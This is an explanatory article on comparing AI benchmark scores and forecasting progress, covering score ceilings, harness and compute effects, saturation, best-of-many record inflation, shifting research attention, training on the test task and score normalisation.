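# Comparing AI performance across benchmarks: how to measure progress without relying on one test

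## What a benchmark score measures, and how it became a basis for forecasts

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers picks the tasks as a shared framework and takes them to represent some wider ability. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or games. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right, though it can also be points in a game or a rating calculated from wins and losses.

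People who forecast AI progress often fit a line to a record curve and extend it. A record curve (also called a state-of-the-art curve) shows the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark up to each date. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) is one example, and runs from 1985. Whether extending the line works depends on what raised the record in the past, and better models are only one possible cause.

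### What goes into a score

Every percentage score lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a system with none of the relevant ability would get. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, random guessing scores about 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a system must fix 500 real problems in open-source software, the floor is practically zero.

The ceiling is the best attainable score, nominally 100% but lower if some of the answer keys are wrong. A revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, gives an idea of how much lower. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and 12 in the top tier, and removed 12 more, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The same models all scored higher after the revision, and their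 ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch's posts as collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The same benchmark had already caused confusion over which versions were tested. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, and Epoch later measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* explained that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed in the meantime.

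A score also depends on the harness (or scaffold), the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. The harness now matters little for plain question-answering. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and sampling settings, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. The harness matters a lot for agents, which take many steps and use tools. Switching it on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. When Epoch upgraded its own harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and the default graph on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now starts from that upgrade. Joining the old scores to the new ones would make the effect of the upgrade look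 like a jump in ability.

A benchmark score depends partly on computing power, both in training and during the test. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, and inference compute is the computation the trained system uses while doing a task. A developer can raise a score by paying for more inference compute. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to get a high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

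A benchmark score can depend even on the test machine's memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits, keeping the harness and tasks the same. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could use memory-intensive methods that had previously failed, such as installing large software libraries. Leading models are often only a few points apart, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched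 their setups.

Two more things can raise a score on SWE-bench Verified in particular. The first is exposure to the benchmark during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported signs that all the models it examined had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and that this helped them pass. The second is that the grader only runs automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed code that the grader had passed, and they would not have merged much of it. The panel was small, but its reviews are enough to show that code can pass the tests without being work the project would accept.

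### Why equal gains in capability give unequal gains in score

Suppose evaluators hold all of this constant. A percentage is still an awkward unit for tracking progress, since it has to flatten at both ends. The usual way to describe the flattening is the logistic curve:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Difficulty is the capability at which a model should reach the midpoint of the score range. Analysts estimate both capability and difficulty from scores, and capability indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index do so for many benchmarks at once. If the benchmark has a floor f and a ceiling c, the expected score is f + (c − f)·σ(x). With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the expected score is σ(x).

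A model four units below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%. One unit of improvement raises it to 1/(1 + e^3), or 4.7%. Near the middle, the same improvement (from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5) raises the score from 38% to 62%. In both cases the odds of success, σ/(1 − σ), grow by the same factor, e ≈ 2.72, but the score rises much less in the first case because the odds start so low that they are still small after the increase.

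Now let the best available model gain exactly one unit every year:

| Year | x | Best score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through years 0 and 1 expects to wait another 15 years for a score of 50%. It takes three. A forecaster who does the same in year 5 predicts 96% for year 6 and an impossible 119% for year 7. Underlying progress was perfectly steady the whole time. (The logistic shape is an assumption, of course. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks will have a more stretched-out curve, and real capability has no obligation to grow by one unit a year.)

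### How fast benchmarks run out of room

Most popular benchmarks end up at the top of the curve, where they become saturated, meaning that scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates good systems. Because of sampling noise, this happens well before scores reach 100%. On a 198-question test, a one-unit gain in capability that raises the score from 95.3% to 98.2% is a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to luck. In the middle of the range, the same gain would produce a difference of about five standard errors.

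*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic count of saturated benchmarks, covering 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. For each one, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five become indistinguishable. It labels an index of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

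Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the age trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private also made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample included only eight private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

The count of 29 is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, the index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it also flags benchmarks on which the top models are bunched together at a low level. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. Second, the standard error depends on a judgement call: the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. This choice can change a benchmark's category.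 Vals AI, a company that has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because it considers the test saturated, lists the top three scores as 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page. For those scores, the index is 0.98 with the square root but 0.61, or "moderate", with all 500 tasks counted. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching between the two versions left only 18.3% in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Because the formula depends on the number of questions, it also partly builds in the study's finding that larger tests saturate less.

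Still, nobody disputes the direction, and harder replacements take time and money to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explores a way to get more information from old tests. It used only tasks that models had solved correctly, so the scores carried no information, and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which system was more capable. Those judgements predicted performance on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a guess based on scores alone. Marking a transcript only as right or wrong therefore discards a good deal of information about capability. The method is not yet dependable, because judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and that is the kind of shift forecasters would most want to catch.

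### From chess ratings to a research agenda

Early forecasts of AI did not use record curves. Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts that in the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo rating of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the trend. (An Elo rating is estimated from wins and losses, and the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected result.) *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trend pointed to 1997 as the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match that year.

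Chess was unusually easy to forecast. An Elo rating has no fixed ceiling, so the curve did not have to flatten as a percentage score does near 100%. It stayed close to straight for decades. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites a compilation in which the best programs climb from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. The chess forecast was also largely a forecast about hardware. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, credits the rise to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

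The forecast's accuracy also depends on which event counts as fulfilling it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning a match does not establish a higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the top machine rating did not pass the top human rating until 2006, so judged by ratings, the forecast was nine years early.

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) that researchers should speak of several "states of the art". The best vision system on an ordinary consumer computer and the best one on the world's largest cluster are both state of the art, and which one matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether a firm will automate a job may care more about the system that runs on the consumer computer. Brundage wanted modellers to state hardware, training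 data and human input as separate variables, and to count a result as more progress if it needed less hand-tuning. His example was DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game.

Brundage also complained that the people who built benchmarks rarely asked how one benchmark related to another. He proposed a hierarchy with single tasks at the bottom, broader abilities such as language or perception in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. He wanted a model that would explain why scores at each level changed over time, but his paper is qualitative and leaves the model's structure and numbers to later empirical work.

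Five years later, forecasters still regarded the basics as unsettled. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate them. Of 32 invited experts, 15 took part, and 12 of those rated the importance of the resulting research questions from 1 to 5. "What performance metrics are relevant and most effective?" averaged 4.26, and how to assess the quality of a metric's signal averaged 4.2, compared with 3.83 for all questions. How best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest, at 4.62. Only seven to nine people rated each of these questions, so the exact order means little. Developing a broader discipline of AI measurement, along the lines of psychometrics, scored lower, at 3.0. Item response theory, the statistics of exam questions on which later capability indices draw, also got 3.0, but only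 two people rated it.

Three problems make it hard to forecast from record curves. First, a curve can steepen or flatten because researchers took up a benchmark or dropped it. Second, scores come in different units, so a percentage with a floor of 25%, a total of game points and an Elo rating cannot simply be averaged. Third, the systems being compared have often had unequal tasks and compute, as successive versions of the Go program AlphaGo did, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better method or more computing power.

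## How shifts in research attention distort the trend on one benchmark

The record on a benchmark can rise just because more people try to beat it, even if AI methods don't improve, and it can stay flat while methods improve because nobody is trying any more. Both effects come from changes in research attention, meaning the people, attempts, tuning and money that go into a benchmark. More attention raises the record because developers can make more attempts and prepare their systems for the particular kind of task on the test.

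### A record is the best of many attempts

Suppose n teams each submit one system, and their scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The record is at or below some score x only if all n scores are, so

P(record ≤ x) = F(x)^n

where F(x) is the chance that a single attempt scores x or less. If scores are normally distributed, ten attempts have an even chance of producing a record above the point where F(x)^10 = 0.5. That means F(x) = 0.933, which is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. For 100 attempts the same calculation gives 2.46. The expected record is slightly higher than these medians, because the maximum has a longer tail on its upper side. It comes to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100.

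The last column below applies this to a benchmark on which attempts average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Attempts so far | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 66.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 73.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 75.4% |

If a benchmark becomes popular and the total number of attempts grows tenfold every year, its record rises from 66% to 70% to 73%, which looks like three years of progress even though the average attempt has not improved. If researchers instead make ten attempts every year, the record reaches 67.5% in the second year and 70% only in the tenth. The field then appears to be running out of ideas, although it had no new ideas in either case.

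New records also keep arriving for a long time even without better methods. If every attempt is equally likely to score highest, the k-th attempt has a 1 in k chance of being the best so far, so 100 attempts should produce about five records (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2). A few record-setting papers are therefore weak evidence of better methods unless we know how many papers failed to set a record.

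The significance of the winning score depends on why the scores differ. If the systems really differ, the best of 100 is better than the average one and should stay better on a new set of questions. If the differences are due to luck, the winner will drop back to the average when retested. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate how large the luck component can get, starting with programs that predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 independent programs there is an 18% chance that at least one will, and its developer could wrongly believe that it can predict coin flips.

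A more realistic case has 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and a test of 3,000 items. The expected best score is 91.7%. With only 1,000 test items it is 92.9%, and with 10,000 it is 91.0%. Many current benchmarks are far smaller than any of these tests. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the expected best score among ten models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, is around 93%.

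The same arithmetic can hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø add a better classifier to their 1,000. Its true accuracy is about 91.1%, high enough to count as significantly better in a one-to-one comparison, but it has only a 10% chance of matching the highest score expected among the 1,000 weaker classifiers.

Real attempts are less independent than this, since teams copy each other's code and train on the same data. In a version of the simulation based on how often leading image classifiers agree, the expected record falls from 91.7% to 91.4%. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that luck therefore inflates records more in young fields, where teams try very different things, than in mature ones, where everybody runs variants of one model. Progress could then appear to slow as a field matures partly because its teams' attempts have become more alike.

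A single company can also supply many of the attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer and the votes determine each model's rating. It found that the site let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is due to chance and well within the published margins of error (roughly 20 points either way), but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from it. Several of the researchers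 work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the identical-copies test doesn't depend on their impartiality.

### Neglect looks like stalled progress

The example also works in reverse. In the first year, 100 teams attempt the benchmark and set a record of 70%. Over the next year, methods improve by one standard deviation, so a typical attempt would score 64% instead of 60%, but most teams have moved on and only five try. Their expected best score is 68.7%. There is about a 70% chance that none of them beats the old record, in which case the curve stays flat even though methods improved substantially.

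Often, nobody even runs the best models on a test. RE-Bench also shows this problem. It is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. When Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts for the end of 2025, the best available result was 1.13, by Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if someone had evaluated them.

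*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest historical survey of how the best results on benchmarks have changed over time. It uses data from 2008 to mid-2021 on 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, so the other half had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

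For 654 benchmarks with enough data, a clustering algorithm sorted 1,079 record curves by shape (a benchmark can have several curves, one for each way of scoring it):

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a curve might go flat. The technology may have stopped improving (technological stagnation), researchers may have lost interest (research intensity stagnation), or scores may have reached the benchmark's ceiling (saturation). For a forecast, technological stagnation is evidence of slower AI progress, lost interest is not evidence either way, and saturation usually means that AI has mastered the test. Nobody can tell from these data how many of the 378 flat curves belong to each cause,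 because the clustering uses only the shape of the curves and all three causes produce the same shape.

The bursts are ambiguous in a similar way. A sharp rise after years without improvement may be a breakthrough, which is how Ott and colleagues tend to read it, or it may be the first serious attempt in years, using methods that had been improving elsewhere. They note that techniques often cross between fields, as when image-recognition networks proved useful for classifying text. If nobody had worked on a benchmark since before such a transfer, years of progress would appear in one jump.

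Gaps in the data could also produce some of these shapes, because a missing record looks the same as a year without progress. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found 14 with new records that the repository should have contained. From these, they estimated that the repository held about a third of all record results. With only 14 papers behind the estimate, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to well over a half. Even at the high end of that range, many record curves from this period are missing points.

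Attention was also very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. They found that 35% of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. The sample is small and the comparison can't establish causes, but neither a leaderboard nor an author's famous employer has much to do with how fast AI is improving at a task. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use in machine learning, likewise found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020.

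The trend on a benchmark depends on who works on it as well as how many people do. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the people and institutions behind them. It grouped researchers into communities using more than co-authorship, and found that communities were more likely to improve the record if they spanned several institutions, mixed different kinds of organisation and kept working over time. Ott and colleagues, summarising the same work, describe the typical record-setters as long-running collaborations between American or Asian universities and large technology companies.

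This complicates the best-of-n model, in which every attempt has an equal chance of setting the record. A persistent group learns from its earlier attempts, so its tenth has a better chance than a newcomer's first. If such a group moves to another benchmark, the record may stall even though the number of submissions barely changes. All 25 benchmarks were popular, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond them. They also point out that results below the record, which a record curve leaves out, are useful for understanding a field's activity.

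### Which benchmarks developers chose in 2025

Before large language models, academic papers strongly influenced which benchmarks got attention. Now a few companies largely make that choice through their launch announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark highlighted in the announcements of 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

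For most of these benchmarks, then, a record curve drawn from the announcements would show one company's progress or contain a single data point. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

Tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning also became less common in announcements during the year, while tests of agents became more common. All 12 of the benchmarks for strategic planning came out in 2025, as did seven of those for coordinating tools. Across all categories, 71.9% of the benchmarks were no more than three years old. A forecaster who follows a mathematics test from 2023 may find fewer new results on it each year, for reasons unrelated to how good models are at mathematics.

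Developers did not seem to avoid benchmarks with known flaws. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published literature directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after that report.

Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. A company may have run a benchmark that it leaves out of its announcement, and outside evaluators may run it too, so the 63.2% figure makes the overlap in testing look smaller than it is. But a company that sees all its scores before deciding which to highlight can bias the comparison by choosing its best ones, just as Meta could pick the best of 27 variants. How often companies do this is unknown, because they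 rarely publish the scores they leave out.

### Forecasters who tried to allow for attention

Some forecasters already take attention into account. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of the year, and 421 took part. Most who had experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of the participants expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

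| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Difficult mathematics | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

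These forecasts are good on the whole, and on FrontierMath they were certainly better than a straight line through the previous year's scores would have been. Of the two most instructive misses, one was too high and the other too low.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some forecasters argued that companies were optimising for this benchmark, since Anthropic often put it first in its announcements and some people had the job of raising the score. Others thought that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, or that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch agreed with all of these arguments and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. Faulty questions did not obviously explain the shortfall, since estimates put the error rate at 5–10% and the models Epoch had run had together solved 87% of the problems.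 Vals AI has since listed a top score of 97.0%, so the forecasters were probably right that the attention would raise scores but expected the rise too soon.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. This seems to be partly because forecasters thought of the tasks as hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions invites scrutiny. They were forecasting published scores and overestimated companies' reluctance to report them.

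Only a few dozen participants explained their reasoning, so we can't tell how much these arguments moved the medians. Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of the time for Cybench, which suggests that the SWE-bench Verified miss was within the uncertainty people had expressed and the Cybench miss was more of a surprise. We can't generalise much from five benchmarks and one year. Still, people can know that companies are targeting a benchmark without knowing how many points that will add by December.

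### Training on the test task

Besides leading to more attempts, attention to a benchmark can lead developers to train models on material that resembles the test, without including the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing between data mixtures based on which gives better benchmark scores. Unlike leaking the answers, it breaks no rule, and the researchers regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

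To measure its effect, they tested 56 openly available language models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that dominated the period: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around that time developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. Then they fitted the equation

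A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

in which A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from random guessing, and C is training compute. Accuracy stays at r until log compute passes a threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same training compute.

The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Taken at face value, this is a large improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance developers get from a given amount of training compute.

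The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, including some that had been guessing at random and made double-digit gains, while newer models improved little. After the training, the difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

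The extra training might hide a real difference between old and new models. The researchers tested for something close to this by creating an artificial gap. They took older models, gave one group extra training on the task and left the other alone, and got a difference much like the one between new and old models. When they then trained both groups, the difference disappeared. So the procedure removes an advantage that comes from task training. The test doesn't show that the procedure would preserve every other kind of advantage, and a real improvement could be too small to distinguish from statistical noise.

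The most convincing evidence that newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests came from changing the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, two other question-answering benchmarks, are usually scored by checking which answer the model considers the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed and the model choosing a letter, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. When the researchers scored MMLU by likely continuations instead, the advantage of newer models shrank and was no longer significant. If newer models had memorised MMLU's questions, the format change should not have created a gap on ARC and HellaSwag.

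Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of training compute, with and without the newer models, and used the area between the two curves as an indicator of progress. When all models were given equal preparation, that area shrank to a sixth of its original size. The models' positions among the 56 ranked also shifted, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

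These models are small by current standards, and both benchmarks are outdated. The researchers report similar patterns on five harder benchmarks and for 36 chat models, but they could only study models with public weights, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading commercial models. An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the effect isn't limited to exam questions. They fine-tuned a model on training mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the data came from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

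### What a targeted benchmark is good for

Targeted benchmarks are still useful, and for some purposes targeting is an advantage. A forecaster may want to know whether AI will be able to do a company's bookkeeping in three years. If the job is valuable, developers will collect bookkeeping data, train on it and try many variants. A benchmark that developers have targeted in this way shows what they can achieve when they try, so it is more relevant to the forecast than a test that everyone ignored.

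Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are sympathetic to a version of this argument. They compare task training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had prepared at altitude did better. The organisers did not ban it, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train. The field's history also supports the argument. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes competitive leaderboard climbing as the main way machine learning has advanced, and argues that anyone who accepts that this progress is real must accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. When researchers built new test sets for popular image benchmarks, accuracy dropped, by around 10% according to Møllersen and Holsbø, because years of competition had inflated the scores. The best methods still kept their order,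 so the ranking was not meaningless.

The reply holds up well for the level of a score, but much less well for the slope of a trend. In the experiment above, older models nearly caught up with newer ones after a modest amount of extra training, so developers could have reached those scores some time before anyone made the effort. The curve of record scores therefore shows when they made it. If developers have now made most of the effort that a benchmark can reward, the slope from that period will not continue, and a forecaster who extends it will be too optimistic.

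Work on one type of model can also displace work on others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) observes that once a type of model becomes popular, it attracts more tuning and follow-up work, which improves its results and makes it more popular still. The paper asks how much progress the same time, computing power and talent would have produced with a different type of model. Scores on a benchmark that everyone targets can't show this, because a new approach has to compete from the start with years of accumulated tricks. A record may therefore show what developers can achieve with one family of methods and understate what they could achieve with another.

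### Possible corrections

Under the best-of-n model, a record can be corrected by counting the attempts and subtracting the expected benefit of taking the best one. With the earlier figures, a record of 70% after 100 attempts implies an average of 60%. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every submission permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time, which would make it possible to count attempts there. Elsewhere, most attempts happen inside companies and leave no public record. Assuming 100 attempts when there were 1,000 makes the estimated average too high by 0.73 standard deviations, or 2.9 points in the example. Similar attempts also raise the expected record less than independent ones do, and there is no standard way to estimate how much less.

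Møllersen and Holsbø propose a statistical correction that pulls all the scores towards a common value until the record expected from the adjusted scores matches the actual one. In a public competition to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams, it lowered the estimate of the best true accuracy from 91.2% to 90.5%. In simulations where the best true accuracy was 90%, it reduced the error, but its estimates were still too high, at 90.5% to 91.3%. The researchers considered it unsuitable for one of their three real datasets. The correction also needs the losing scores, which record curves leave out, and it adjusts only for luck in testing. If a benchmark's popularity has led teams to find a model that really is better at that one test, the correction will not remove that gain, and the trend will still reflect the popularity.

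A more ambitious approach is to model effort directly, by including the number of papers, the spending or the compute devoted to a benchmark as a variable alongside the date. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend that competitions take account of resource use, which would help to supply the data. But effort and capability usually rise together, and a single curve can't separate them. Researchers also move to benchmarks where progress has begun, so improvements that attracted attention could be mistaken for results of it. The equation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted illustrates the limits of this approach. It revealed the 7-point and 19-point gaps, but it took an experiment to find out where they came from.

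Preparing every model equally before comparing them, as that experiment did, is probably the cleanest correction available. The evaluator needs access to the models' weights or at least a way to fine-tune them, a large supply of relevant training data, and money for computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or may not exist for many tasks, and that a developer's training on proprietary data would be hard to match. Data for long agentic tasks seems particularly hard to get, since a single worked example can take hours to produce.

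Evaluators can also keep some tests that nobody is targeting. If scores on a popular coding benchmark rise sharply while scores on an obscure one barely move, task-specific preparation is a likely reason. But a good obscure test seldom stays obscure. Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025 and was already the ninth most popular benchmark in that year's announcements. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because preparation carries over between tests of the same type. The models in the fine-tuning experiment reached similar scores on ARC and HellaSwag after training on other multiple-choice questions. An untargeted test therefore needs an unfamiliar kind of task as well as unfamiliar questions. Fewer people will run it, so its highest recorded score will tend to lag behind what the best models can do, and if it is new it will have no past trend to extend.

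## Normalised scores, averages and performance profiles

Averaging over many benchmarks would make a forecaster less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but the scores are in different units and can't be added up. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) found 187 distinct metrics across 2,298 benchmark datasets, even after merging synonyms (the F1 score appeared under 63 names). On some metrics, such as error rates, a lower number is better.

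Score ranges differ enormously even between video games. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021), scores run from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command. An agent that goes from the worst possible score in Pong to a perfect one gains 42 points. Improving at Chopper Command by about 0.004% of the range would raise its average score just as much.

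### Rescaling between two reference points

The usual remedy is to rescale each score linearly:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Normalising a score rescales it so that the benchmark's floor becomes 0 and its ceiling becomes 1. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 62.5% becomes (62.5 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, where the floor is practically zero, the same score becomes 0.625. Because the rescaling is linear, it doesn't correct for the way scores flatten near the floor and ceiling.

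Many games have no practical ceiling, so researchers use human play as the upper reference point and random play as the lower one:

human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

An agent with a human-normalised score of 2 beats random play by twice the human's margin.

The reference points also act as weights. If we average over M games, agent A's lead over agent B is

(1/M) · Σ (score of A − score of B) / (human − random)

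so a raw point counts for more in games where the human did little better than random play. Suppose that random play scores 0 in two games, while humans score 100 in the first and 300 in the second. Agent A scores 50 and 300, which averages 0.75 after normalisation. Agent B scores 100 and 100, which averages 0.67. Then someone recruits a better human player, who scores 600 in the second game. A's average falls to 0.50 and B's only to 0.58, so B is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

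This happens with real agents too. The human scores for Atari are contested, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, normalise by the world record instead. According to Fan, the agent MuZero has a much higher median than the agent GDI-H3 when average human play is the reference, but a lower one when the world record is. (Fan argues for using world records, and also helped to develop GDI-H3.)

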